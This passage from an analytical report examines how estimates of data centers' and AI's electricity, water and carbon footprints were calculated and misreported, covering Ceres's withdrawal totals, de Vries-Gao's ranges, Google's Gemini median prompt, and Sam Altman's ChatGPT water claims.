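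Efoui Hess and Geist accept the unit error but say it explains 90% of the difference from Kamiya's first estimate. That is true in kilograms, because the correction removed 1.4 of the 1.56 kg between the two estimates. The error explains less of the gap when the estimates are compared as ratios. It made the original figure eight times too high, and the corrected figure was still about five times Kamiya's. After the December update, the corrected figure was 11 times Kamiya's, so by this measure the think tank's other assumptions accounted for more of the gap than the unit error did.

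Most of that remaining gap comes from how the two estimates calculate network electricity. The Shift Project multiplied the data in a video by an amount of electricity per gigabyte. Kamiya first did the same with lower values, then switched to electricity per hour of viewing, on the advice of experts who consider the per-gigabyte method unsuitable for video. However, The Shift Project underestimated the electricity used by viewers' devices by a factor of four, because it assumed that people watch only on phones and laptops, while 70% of Netflix viewing is on televisions.

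Efoui Hess and Geist reply that Kamiya's own results vary by a factor of 32 between his extreme scenarios, and that their corrected figure is close to that of a peer-reviewed study from 2014. Kamiya answers that the 2014 study used data from 2011, and that data centers and networks have been doubling their efficiency every couple of years. This is a good reason to prefer his lower estimate for 2019, though he revised his own figure by more than half within ten months, which shows that it was uncertain too.

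One of Kamiya's arguments against the corrected figure is misleading. He calculates that the figure implies 94 TWh a year for Netflix streaming, 200 times the 0.45 TWh that Netflix reported. But Netflix's number doesn't include viewers' televisions or the networks that carry the video. Kamiya's own estimate of 0.077 kWh per hour comes to about 9.4 TWh a year, or 21 times what Netflix reported, and he attributes only 5% of that to data centers. A fair comparison would use his own estimate, which would make the corrected figure about ten times too high.

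Kamiya also attributes the 1.6 kg figure to the July 2019 report, and the IEA's page still did so after the update. Efoui Hess and Geist say that the figure came only from the interview and that the report used a different method, so the error did not affect the published results.

### Why readers could find the errors

A unit error multiplies a number by an exact factor, so the original number can still be recognizable. Masley could recognize that Hao's 5 million liters came from the utility's 5 million cubic meters, and Kamiya could recognize that 24 megabits came from 3. The 140 Wh figure for an email had no similar factor linking it to an original number.

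Masley and Kamiya could also check the calculations behind the figures. Hao's endnote listed both volumes and the division, and when Masley could not find the source for one of the volumes, Hao posted it. The Shift Project had put its spreadsheets online. Without the endnote, Masley could still have shown that the sentence was implausible, but readers would not have known whether the mistake was in the figure for the data center's water use, the figure for the residents' water use or the comparison between them.

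Both errors were corrected because Hao and The Shift Project responded when challenged. Hao published her correction about a month after replying to Masley, and The Shift Project published its own less than four months after Kamiya's article. Hao's case also shows why a public calculation helps even a careful author. She had suspected the unit error before publication, but local contacts confirmed the number and she let it stand. Masley checked the number against how much water people need to drink, a comparison that didn't rely on anyone's confirmation.

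The disagreements that remained after both corrections were about things only the companies could measure. Keilbach (2025) argues in *(Non)Knowing the Environmental Impact of Video Streaming* that the lack of clear data on streaming's footprint serves corporate interests. Efoui Hess and Geist say that companies rarely disclose enough to estimate any one service's footprint. The Oregon data that Masley used to estimate likely water use was also hard to get. According to WIRED, the city fought a newspaper in court for months in 2022 to keep Google's water use secret, and Google began publishing figures for its data centers only after that lawsuit.

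## National totals and forecasts: withdrawals, scenarios and ranges

On August 25, 2026, Bloomberg Law ran the headline "Data centers use more water than California cities, study says," which the Water Education Foundation carried in its news digest. The study, *Water Behind the Watts*, came from Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on environmental risks. Ceres estimated that generating electricity for data centers in seven states takes 3.4 trillion gallons of fresh water a year. That is 10.4 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons), compared with the 8 million or so that California's cities need.

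The headline is misleading because power plants return most of this water. *Thirst for Data*, a report on state water laws by Anderson and Stellato, puts the water consumed to power all US data centers in 2023 at 211 billion gallons, or 650,000 acre-feet. This is the Berkeley laboratory's estimate of nearly 800 billion liters, converted to American units. It equals about 8% of the water California's cities use, or twice Nevada's allocation from the Colorado River.

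### What Ceres counted

Latitude Media's *Data centers hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* explains how Ceres estimated the water used to generate electricity for data centers. Ceres identified more than 1,400 power plants in Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona, seven states that host about half of US data centers. Only 194 of the plants reported their water use, and nobody had independently verified those reports. For the rest, Ceres used the World Resources Institute's standard rates of water use for each type of generation. It then attributed part of each state's total to data centers, based on their estimated share of the state's electricity use in 2024.

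Ceres acknowledges that the last step is rough, because a data center's power may come from a regional grid that spans several states. Kirsten James, who directs Ceres's water program, told Latitude Media that the analysis showed the scale of the problem "at least directionally" but wasn't a precise science.

Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* describes the total as withdrawals, which include water that power plants later return. California accounts for almost 1.4 trillion gallons, the most of the seven states, because it depends most on hydropower. Evaporation from reservoirs, which ESG Dive links to California's total, cannot explain a number this large. The highest US rate listed by Li and colleagues, Washington State's 9.5 liters per kWh, already includes reservoir evaporation. At that rate, 1.4 trillion gallons would correspond to 558 TWh of electricity, almost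 three times what all US data centers used in 2024. Most of California's total is therefore probably water that flowed through turbines and straight back into a river.

The comparison with California's cities may depend on that water. If it makes up more than about 56% of California's total, leaving it out would bring the seven states' total below 8 million acre-feet.

Dividing each total by the electricity it covers shows how much the method matters:

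| Estimate | What it counts | Liters per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own figure, 2024 | Consumption | 3.9 |
| Berkeley laboratory, US data centers, 2023 | Consumption, with reservoir evaporation | 4.5 |
| Li and colleagues, US average | Withdrawal, without water through turbines | 43.8 |
| Ceres, if the seven states used all US data center electricity | Withdrawal | 67 |
| Ceres, if they used half of it | Withdrawal | 134 |

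The Ceres total is 16 times the national consumption estimate, although it covers only about half the country's data centers. Per kWh, it is closer to 30 times as high. Most of the difference comes from counting water withdrawn rather than water consumed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Freshwater use by US power plants* (2014), water-cooled plants withdrew 60 to 170 billion gallons a day in 2008 and consumed 2.8 to 5.9 billion, roughly 3% to 5% of withdrawals. Counting water that passes through turbines widens the gap further.

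Growth in data center electricity use explains very little of the difference between Berkeley's estimate for 2023 and Ceres's for 2024. Latitude Media cited the Berkeley estimate and added that a lot had changed since 2023, but Berkeley's figures for US data center electricity use rose only from 176 TWh in 2023 to 192 TWh in 2024.

The power plant figures for the six states other than California may also have raised the total. These states account for about 2 trillion gallons, and in Ohio, Georgia and Virginia more than 90% of the water is for gas, coal and nuclear plants. If the seven states used half of US data center electricity, the six would average at least 79 liters per kWh, compared with 43.8 nationally. Their plants may withdraw more water than most, or the standard rates may be too high for them.

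### From "depend on" to "consume"

Ceres helped to create the confusion. Its list of key findings, reprinted in Maven's Notebook's *CERES REPORT* (2026), never uses the word "withdrawal". Under a heading about "water use", Ceres wrote that data centers depend on 3.4 trillion gallons, and it compared that total with the annual water use of Los Angeles, Phoenix and Washington, D.C. A reporter who read only the key findings would have had no reason to suspect that most of the water is returned.

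Bloomberg Law changed "depend on" to "use". Two weeks later, TechRadar published *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026), with a page description that wrongly said data centers "consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water".

Mark (2026) posted a summary on Investment Watch Blog under the same headline, with the caveat that the figure "might be a bit overstated" because it counts withdrawals, including hydropower water that returns to the river immediately. The figure is 16 times the national consumption estimate, so "a bit" understates the difference.

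Even the more careful coverage mixed up withdrawals and consumption. Trellis correctly described the total as withdrawals but also wrote that "water consumption" varies with the source of power. ESG Dive made a different mistake with the 2030 forecast, reporting that indirect water use could increase *by* 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons. Latitude Media gives the forecast as a rise from 3.4 trillion gallons in 2024 *to* between 4 and 8 trillion.

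### The case for counting withdrawals

Ceres wants investors and companies to consider what happens when water runs short. A power plant that returns nearly all its cooling water still needs that water to run, so a drought can threaten the electricity supply even where plants consume little. Ceres found that 66% of the water-using plants in the seven states were in areas with medium-high to extremely high water stress. James told Latitude Media that even if data centers' share is relatively small, planners need to know what "any incremental withdrawal" could mean for a river basin.

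Wierman and Ren (2026) argue in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that many communities cannot supply the peak amount of water that data centers need directly for cooling on the hottest days of the year, whatever the annual total. Operators may then have to use dry cooling, which needs more electricity just when the grid is under most strain.

Both arguments are good reasons to publish withdrawals for a particular river or water system. They give much less support to a total for seven states, which combines rivers that have plenty of water with rivers that have almost none. They also don't justify comparing that total with a city's water use. Cities return some of their water as treated sewage, so California's 8 million acre-feet isn't all consumed either, but a city can't return nearly all of its supply within minutes, as a hydroelectric dam does.

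The ambiguity could soon enter official statistics. Anderson and Stellato describe AB-2619, a California bill pending in June 2026 that would require data centers to report their "indirect water use" when they renew a business license. The bill defines this as the water *withdrawn* to generate their electricity, so a reporter could quote a company's official figure accurately and still mislead readers.

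Companies disclose very little about indirect use. Of the four largest operators, only Meta publishes a figure. It covers consumption, and in 2024 it was more than 20 times Meta's direct use. Amazon told Latitude Media that it tracks indirect consumption but is waiting for a common standard. Google said it concentrates on direct use because that is what it controls.

### Half of Britain's water

Li and colleagues had published a similar total for the whole world. They started from de Vries's projection that AI would use 85 to 134 TWh of electricity in 2027, and estimated that this would require withdrawing 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water. They compared that with half of the United Kingdom's annual withdrawals, or four to six times Denmark's. They expected AI to consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters, one-eleventh of the amount withdrawn.

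The comparison with Britain is fair because both figures are withdrawals. But the paper's abstract includes only the withdrawal estimate, so readers who stop there won't learn how much of the water returns to its source.

In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, which is the withdrawal range converted to gallons. The consumption range is about 100 to 160 billion gallons. When she corrected the Chilean data center figure in December 2025, she also changed "consume" to "use" and "fresh" to "predominantly fresh", and explained that the total covers cooling and electricity generation. The corrected sentence compares the total with half the water "annually withdrawn in the UK".

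The new sentence is accurate, but "withdrawal" would have been better than "use". Hao says the two terms are equally correct, but only "withdrawal" implies that some of the water may return. Adding the consumption range would have made the difference clear.

If the seven states accounted for half of US data center electricity use in 2024, their data centers used about 96 TWh, which is within the range that Li and colleagues assumed for the world's AI. Yet Ceres's total of 3.4 trillion gallons is two to three times the withdrawal that Li and colleagues projected. Their projection used about 49 liters per kWh and left out water flowing through turbines.

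### Google and Ireland

De Vries made the 2027 projection in the same 2023 commentary that introduced the 3 Wh figure. The commentary's other scenario, in which chatbots answer every Google search and use as much electricity as Ireland, relied on an outside estimate of 512,821 servers. Running them all at full power gives:

- 512,821 servers × 6.5 kW × 8,760 hours = 29.2 TWh a year

De Vries described a scenario in which Google's AI uses as much electricity as Ireland, but he called it a worst case and said the cost of the servers and the limited supply of chips could prevent it. Without those caveats, the comparison with Ireland sounds like a forecast.

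Google's later disclosures allow a rough check on the scenario. Its data centers used 30.8 TWh in 2024, according to company figures collected in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers and what this could* (de Vries-Gao, 2025). (De Vries now publishes as de Vries-Gao.) AI would have had to account for 95% of that total to match the scenario, but the total also includes ordinary search, YouTube, email and cloud customers.

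De Vries based his projection for 2027 on server shipments. He assumed that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, could ship 1.5 million servers a year by then, each drawing 6.5 to 10.2 kW. Running them continuously would take 85 to 134 TWh a year. He considered this estimate more realistic than his other scenario, which he thought unlikely and which had not happened by 2024, but the estimate proved too low. Ritchie's estimate for AI-focused data centers in 2025 is 155 TWh, already above the top of de Vries's range two years early, although those centers also do some other work.

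### "Dig more coal" and the flat decade

An older forecast of computing's electricity use started from a wrong estimate of current use. In "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", published in Forbes in May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that the internet already accounted for about 8% of US electricity use. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade.

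Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory checked the assumptions about each type of equipment and found the 8% figure about eight times too high. Later work at the laboratory put all office, telephone and network equipment at roughly 3%. The forecast that the share would reach half within a decade was also wrong. In 2024, 15 years after that decade ended, US data centers used 4.7% of the country's electricity. That figure excludes home computers and phone networks, which Huber and Mills counted, but adding them would still leave the total far below half.

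Koomey has continued to criticize this kind of estimate. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, he and Masanet write that many recent assessments of AI "lack rigor" and that all effects of its use are deeply uncertain.

Their own work has been easy to misuse in the opposite direction. In a 2020 paper in Science, Eric Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues estimated that data centers worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018. Electricity use rose only 6% while computing grew more than sixfold. Servers became more efficient, each did more work, and companies moved computing from small server rooms to large cloud data centers with better cooling.

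The paper was a strong rebuttal to people who had assumed that electricity use must grow as fast as internet traffic. But the trend it described did not last:

| Year | Data centers worldwide (TWh) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 194 | Masanet and colleagues |
| 2018 | 205 | Masanet and colleagues |
| 2023 | 360 | IEA |
| 2024 | 415 | IEA |
| 2025 | 485 | IEA |

The two sets of estimates use different methods, so the increase between 2018 and 2023 is only approximate. But the IEA's own figures rose 35% in two years.

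None of this shows that the 2020 paper was wrong about 2010 to 2018. Masanet and colleagues wrote that efficiency gains could offset roughly one more doubling of computing, and they urged governments to prepare for growth after that. Anyone who cites the flat electricity use of those years as evidence that AI won't raise demand is treating a historical estimate as a forecast, just as people treated the Ireland scenario as one.

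### New York City and the world's bottled water

In a December 2025 paper in the journal Patterns, de Vries-Gao estimated AI's carbon emissions that year at 32.6 to 79.7 million tons of carbon dioxide and its water consumption at 312.5 to 764.6 billion liters. He compared the emissions with New York City's 52.2 million tons in 2023, and the water with the 446 billion liters of bottled water that people consume worldwide each year.

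The calculation has three steps:

1. In earlier work, de Vries-Gao had estimated that the world's AI systems needed 9.4 gigawatts of power at the end of 2024 and could need 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Over a full year, those levels amount to 82 and 201 TWh.
2. The IEA's estimates of data center emissions imply 0.396 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh. Multiplying gives 32.6 and 79.7 million tons.
3. For water, his totals work out at 3.79 liters per kWh, about 3.40 at power plants and 0.39 at data centers. This gives the 312.5 and 764.6 billion liters.

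The low figures therefore apply AI's January power use to the whole year, and the high figures apply its December power use. Neither level is likely to have held all year. If power use rose steadily, it averaged 16.2 gigawatts, which means about 142 TWh of electricity, 56 million tons of carbon dioxide and 539 billion liters of water. The electricity figure is close to Ritchie's 155 TWh, which comes from IEA data. On these assumptions, the comparison with New York City is reasonable, but the top of each range is clearly too high for the whole year.

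Several news outlets nevertheless used the top of the range. eWeek's *AI Surge in 2025 Generated As Much CO2 As NYC* gave only the upper limits, 80 million metric tons and "up to 765 billion liters". iAfrica dropped the "up to" for water and reported that AI had consumed "about 765 billion litres". Both put the 80 million tons at more than 8% of global aviation emissions. If AI's emissions had risen steadily through the year, the share would be about 6%.

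Others dropped the range and reported the comparison with bottled water as a finding. De Vries-Gao had written only that AI's water footprint "may be in the same range", and the bottom of the range is 30% below bottled-water demand. The Guardian reported that AI's water use "now exceeds the entirety of global bottled-water demand", according to the excerpt MicroWave posted in *AI boom has caused same CO2 emissions in 2025 as New York*. The Irish Examiner used the same words in *AI boom has released same amount of CO2 in 2025 as New*.

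Some coverage reported the numbers under an inaccurate headline. Dodds, in *AI data centers may have created as much pollution as New York*, gave the full carbon range in the Independent. Milton, in *AI may be using the power of New York and as much*, gave both ranges in a summary for the Australian Science Media Centre, but the headline presented a comparison of emissions as one of power. New York's emissions also come from heating buildings and driving cars, so equal emissions don't mean equal electricity use.

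### Uncertainty outside the range

The published range covers only uncertainty about how much power AI used. De Vries-Gao kept the carbon and water rates fixed, although he warned that they vary widely. At the American sites he studied, local grids ranged from 0.17 to 0.46 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and from 0.68 to 11.98 liters of water per kWh.

The carbon rate may be slightly low. He divided the IEA's 182 million tons by the 460 TWh that power plants generated for data centers, then applied the result to the electricity that AI systems use. Data centers used about 415 TWh, and the rest was presumably lost between the power plants and the data centers. Dividing by 415 TWh would raise the carbon estimates by about 11%.

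The water rate is much less certain. Tech companies mostly don't disclose indirect water use, so de Vries-Gao estimated it from the locations of American data centers owned by Meta, Apple and Google. Meta and Apple publish each site's electricity use, and he matched those figures with the Berkeley laboratory's water rates for local grids.

Google publishes only the water each site uses directly. De Vries-Gao estimated each site's electricity use from that figure by assuming that every site used 1.04 liters of water per kWh of computing, the company's average. This makes a site that uses little water appear to use little electricity. By this method, Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, used 799 megawatt-hours in 2023, enough to run about nine AI servers for a year. Without Google, the average rises from 3.40 to 4.08 liters per kWh.

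Three sites in Oregon also raise the average substantially. Meta's and Apple's data centers in Prineville and Google's in The Dalles account for 9% of the electricity in the sample but 30% of the water. Their local grids have rates of around 11 liters per kWh, presumably because of evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, as in neighboring Washington State. Without those three sites, the average would be about 2.6 liters per kWh.

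De Vries-Gao then applied the American average to AI worldwide. He argues that the IEA's global rate of 1.04 liters per kWh at power plants is too low, because Meta reports 3.92 liters and Berkeley's estimate is 4.52. Both figures are consistent with his, but the IEA may have left out reservoir evaporation. Also, more than half of the world's data center capacity is outside the United States.

Whether AI's estimated water use exceeds the world's bottled-water consumption depends on the rate assumed for water used per unit of electricity. With 142 TWh of electricity and the same on-site water use, the IEA's rate gives about 200 billion liters, less than half the bottled-water total, while Berkeley's gives about 700 billion, which exceeds it.

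The comparison is also uneven because the 446 billion liters counts only the water inside the bottles. It leaves out the water used to make the plastic and to generate electricity for the bottling plants, while about 90% of AI's total is water used at power plants. At de Vries-Gao's rate, AI's on-site water use comes to about 55 billion liters for the year, or an eighth of the bottled water.

He presented the estimates partly as an argument for disclosure. None of the 11 companies whose reporting he checked published figures for AI alone, and two, ByteDance and CoreWeave, published no environmental reports. In its press release, his university, VU Amsterdam, blamed the companies for withholding data that would reveal AI's true impact.

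## Figures that make AI look cheaper than it is

Google had released some of the missing data four months before de Vries-Gao's paper. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's chatbot, uses 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 mL of water (about five drops), and emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Google measured the electricity carefully, but within a narrow scope. The water and carbon figures are low partly because of what Google chose to count.

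### What Google measured

Earlier benchmarks mostly covered the AI chips alone. Elsworth and colleagues recorded the power drawn by all the machines serving Gemini, including those that run small supporting models to sort and rank requests. They added up the energy over a day or longer and divided it by the number of prompts:

| Part of the system | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 58% |
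| Host machines' processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods and failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

Google could have published a figure of 0.10 Wh if it had counted only the chips in its most efficient data centers. Jae-Won Chung, who helps run an AI energy benchmark at the University of Michigan, called Google's study "the most comprehensive analysis so far" (Crownhart, 2025, *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*).

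Elsworth and colleagues' figures leave out training, users' devices, outside networks, and all image and video generation. But in Google's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) called the figures "the most complete view of AI's overall footprint". They added in footnotes that the figures don't represent every Gemini text prompt and that no independent third party has verified them.

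Google calculated its "median" by ranking the models behind Gemini rather than individual prompts. It ranked the models by their average energy per prompt and published the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The figure would therefore be the same however much energy the higher-ranked models used. If 60% of prompts went to a model that uses 0.24 Wh per prompt and 40% to one that uses 2.4 Wh, Google's method would give 0.24 Wh, but the average across all prompts would be 1.1 Wh. Google has not published the real shares.

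Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort an average. The median is a good choice for telling users about an ordinary question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give a total, and Google didn't disclose that number either. The climate writer Ketan Joshi objects in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* that Google could easily have published the average and the range as well. Ren criticized Google for not saying how long the median prompt was.

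Google reported a 33-fold efficiency gain for the year to May 2025, which implies that its median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024 (33 times 0.24 Wh). That is more than twice the 3 Wh that critics consider too high for ChatGPT in 2023. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models, including smaller ones that Google trained to imitate its larger ones. Moving most users to a smaller model would lower the median even if the larger model became no more efficient.

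### Adding the water used at power plants

Google counted only the water its data centers consume, mostly for cooling. For each prompt, it multiplied the electricity used by the computing equipment, about 0.22 Wh, by 1.15 liters per kWh. "They're just hiding the critical information," Ren told The Verge (Calma, in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*). De Vries-Gao said the figure showed only "the tip of the iceberg".

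Google hasn't published a rate for the indirect water use of its own electricity, so adding it to the full 0.24 Wh means borrowing one:

| Source of the power plant rate | Liters per kWh | Power plants (mL) | Total (mL) | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Google's figure) | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 5 |
| IEA, world average | 1.04 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 10 |
| Li and colleagues, US average | 3.14 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 20 |
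| Berkeley laboratory, US data centers | 4.52 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 27 |

Google's figure for the water used per Gemini prompt is between a fifth and a half of the total. The highest estimate of the total counts evaporation from reservoirs and assumes that Gemini's electricity is typical of US data centers. Even at that estimate, 500 mL of water would cover about 370 prompts.

Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, got 32 drops because he rounded Google's 0.24 Wh up to 0.3. He complained that The Verge called Google's figure of five drops misleading without giving readers a better one. The only other water figure in the story was 50 mL, or 1,000 drops, which is much further from the likely total than Google's. Masley also argued that leaving out indirect water was not deceptive, since Google's paper defined what it counted. That is a fair defense of the paper,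 but not of the announcement, which used the phrase "most complete view".

Masley and Ren agree that one of Google's comparisons was misleading. Elsworth and colleagues described 0.26 mL as "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates" of 45 to 50 mL, which makes the older estimate look about 190 times as high as Google's. The 50 mL came from the top of the range that Li and colleagues gave for GPT-3, which, unlike Google's figure, includes water used at power plants. Li and colleagues' US average was 2.2 mL on site and 16.9 mL in total, so a like-for-like comparison gives a ratio of about 8 for on-site water and 13 for the total. Gemini still uses much less water, partly because it is a 2025 model and GPT-3 dates from 2020.

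Google declined to answer most of The Verge's questions on the record and said only that it was open to submitting the paper for peer review. It later said it reported only direct water use because that is the part it controls. This seems inconsistent with the paper, which counts the carbon from power plants that Google doesn't control. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability and a co-author of the paper, also told Latitude Media that the company's purchases of carbon-free energy reduce indirect water use. That is true of wind and solar power, but nuclear power is also carbon-free and needs a lot of cooling water.

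### Carbon after purchases

Google calculated carbon emissions using a market-based rate, which gives it credit for the clean electricity it buys. In 2024 this rate was 94 grams per kWh, compared with a location-based rate of 345 grams for the grids where its data centers operate. At the location-based rate, the median prompt emits about 0.09 grams instead of 0.03. Both figures include 0.01 grams mainly from making the hardware. Ren and de Vries-Gao both said Google should have reported the location-based result too. Elsworth and colleagues listed both rates, so readers can calculate the higher result themselves, but they reported emissions only at the lower rate.

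Google's choice not to use grid emissions rates also made the trend look better. Google says that emissions per prompt fell 44-fold in a year. With grid rates, the reduction would be about 35-fold, because the grids became only slightly cleaner.

### What news stories left out

Three of the more careful reports on Google's study warned readers about different omissions: Crownhart's for MIT Technology Review, Calma's for The Verge and Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025).

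| Did the story mention that... | Axios | Crownhart | Calma |
|---|---|---|---|
| the figure is a median? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| it excludes images and video? | Yes | Yes | No |
| it excludes training? | Yes | No | No |
| the carbon figure is market-based? | No | Yes | Yes |
| it excludes indirect water use? | No | No | Yes |

Google's Savannah Goodman told Axios that the company started with text because that was the most consistent request it received. Adele Peters (2025), writing for Fast Company, kept the words "median text prompt" and warned that other models might be very different, citing an outside estimate of up to 40 Wh per prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.

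Other outlets were vaguer about what the figure covered. CBS News wrote about a "typical" query and compared it with the average for ChatGPT, although an average and a median can differ widely. Crouse (2025), in *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*, opened with what "one Gemini app text prompt" requires. Tom's Guide, in *Google Reveals the Shocking Environmental Cost of a Single AI Prompt*, promised "exactly" how much energy, water and carbon a prompt takes, though it mentioned the median in the next paragraph. TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses* included the critics' objections but gave the carbon figure as 0.003 grams, a tenth of the correct figure.

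### Sam Altman's figures for ChatGPT

Two months before Google's study, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published figures without explaining how they were calculated. His blog post of June 10, 2025 said that the average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours" and 0.000085 gallons of water (0.32 mL) (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman didn't say whether the average included images, long reasoning tasks, idle servers or cooling. Elsworth and colleagues wrote that the figures were impossible to compare with other estimates without a published method. That criticism also helped Google present its own figures.

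The energy figure of 0.34 Wh is plausible for ordinary text, because independent estimates are close to it. The water figure of 0.32 mL almost certainly covers only the data center. Together they imply 0.95 liters per kWh, less than a third of Li and colleagues' average for the water consumed by US power plants alone. Adding the water used to generate the electricity, at the Berkeley laboratory's rate, would bring the total to about 1.9 mL.

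Of nine outlets that carried the figures, six told readers that Altman had given no source or explanation. The Verge called the water statistic "unsourced" (Jay Peters, in *Sam Altman claims an average ChatGPT query uses*). Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment and got no answer, and Wccftech mentioned the lack of a method in its headline. To Vima also noted that the method was missing. Xataka On's *Sam Altman Claims ChatGPT's Water and Energy Consumption Is Negligible* did too, but added that Epoch AI's estimate supported the energy figure. BGR's *How Much Energy And Water Does ChatGPT Consume?* said "we finally know" before saying that the basis was unclear.

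The other three stories opened more confidently. Kumar (2025), in *This is how much energy a single search query consumes on ChatGPT*, wrote that Altman had "revealed" the figures, BusinessDay wrote that he had "disclosed" them, and Sherwood News called them "hard numbers". Nine stories are too few to measure coverage as a whole, and Luccioni and colleagues' count of articles ended two months before Altman's post.

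### Seventeen gallons

When asked about water at a summit in India in February 2026, Altman brought up internet posts claiming that ChatGPT uses "17 gallons of water for each query or whatever" and called this "completely untrue", according to Business Today (2026).

He was right that the number is absurd. Seventeen gallons is 64 liters, about 125 times The Washington Post's figure for an email and exactly 200,000 times his own figure from the previous June. But no researcher, public agency or major news outlet appears to have made the claim, so rejecting it did not address any of the published estimates. The number turns up mainly in reports of his denial. It may be a garbled version of the bottle claim, since 500 mL is about 17 fluid ounces, but nothing confirms this.

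Altman also said that concerns about water were "totally fake" because OpenAI no longer used evaporative cooling. Fortune (2026) reported the weaker claim that data centers had "largely moved away" from it. His earlier figures suggest substantial evaporation, because 0.95 liters per kWh is more than twice the average that the Berkeley laboratory modeled for US data centers in 2023. Either the June 2025 figure was too high, cooling changed a great deal in eight months, or the statement in India was too broad. Changing how data centers are cooled also doesn't eliminate the water used at power plants.

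In the same interview Altman accepted that AI's total energy consumption was a fair concern, "not per query, but in total".

### One almond

On a podcast around the beginning of September 2026, Altman said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as producing one California almond, and that a very large modern data center uses about as much as an office building. Free Press Journal reported that he cited the almond figure from memory and said it might be off. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water* attributed both claims to Altman but omitted that caveat.

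CalMatters' *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026), a fact-check by a California news site, concluded that nobody outside the industry could verify the numbers. Ren said that water use depends on factors including the site, the weather, the cooling system and the length of the prompt and answer. In the page title for browsers and search engines, CalMatters went further and said that the claim "doesn't hold up".

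Although the claim can't be verified, it is possible to see what it would require. Tom's Guide's *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?* gives 1.1 gallons (4.16 liters) as the most widely cited estimate for growing an almond. Dividing by 38,000 leaves 0.11 mL per query, a third of the 0.32 mL that Altman had published in 2025. With his earlier figure, an almond equals about 13,000 queries. (Tom's Guide says roughly 11,000.)

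There are at least two ways he could have arrived at 38,000:

- A broader estimate of 12 liters per almond also counts rainfall and an allowance for pollution. Divided by 0.32 mL, it gives 37,500 queries. This would compare the almond's widest footprint with the chatbot's narrowest.
- If a query still uses 0.34 Wh, then 0.11 mL means 0.32 liters per kWh on site. Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, reported an average of 0.27 in 2025, so the number could be about right for cooling water in efficient data centers.

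Neither version of the almond comparison counts the water used to generate electricity. The estimate that includes it is 1.9 mL per query, which makes one almond equal to about 2,200 queries. Another fact-check, summarized in Media Bias Fact Check's *Does one California almond use as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries?* (2026), rated the claim "mostly false" and suggested 1,000 to 10,000 queries per almond.

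Altman's broader point, that a short text query uses little water, holds even at 2,200 queries per almond. But his figure makes the water use look about 17 times smaller than that rate implies, and it excludes training and the growing number of long agent tasks.

### Could AI cut world emissions by 5 to 10%?

The most ambitious of the reassuring figures is the claim that AI "could mitigate 5 to 10% of global greenhouse gas emissions by 2030". Luccioni and colleagues trace it to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, which repeated the range in a 2023 report that Google commissioned. World emissions are roughly 50 billion tons a year, so the claimed saving is 2.5 to 5 billion tons, or 14 to 27 times the IEA's estimate of 182 million tons of emissions from the electricity that all data centers use.

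According to Luccioni and colleagues, BCG based the range on its experience using AI to improve clients' operations but did not publish its calculations. The 2023 report describes the kinds of projects in slightly more detail but does not show how savings from individual projects add up to a share of the world's emissions.

To check the range, a reader would need to know how much each type of project saved, how much of the world's emissions came from similar activities, and how many organizations BCG expected to adopt AI by 2030. Results from clients may not apply to other organizations, since companies that pay consultants to cut emissions probably have more to gain than most. Luccioni and colleagues add that a proper calculation has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without AI, and allow for rebound effects, in which people do more of an activity because it has become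 cheaper or more efficient. Published standards for estimating avoided emissions already require this.

Critics could test the bottle-per-email figure against server power and prices. No similar test exists for a forecast of emissions savings across the whole economy, so the 5 to 10% range is unsupported but not disproved. AI may well cut emissions in particular industries.

The claim still spread to research papers and the news. Luccioni and colleagues cite one headline that attributed it to a "study" and another that began "Google says". The second hinted at who had an interest in the number, but neither mentioned that a consultancy had produced it from its own client work.

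*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examines a related reassurance, that greater efficiency makes the growth of AI sustainable. It applies five tests to such claims: whether the claim measures total use or only use per task, whether it leaves out parts of the system, whether companies use the savings for further growth, whether the burden merely moves elsewhere, and whether any binding limit exists. In reports by Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the data center company Equinix, the researchers found efficiency gains and clean-energy purchases alongside rising total demand.

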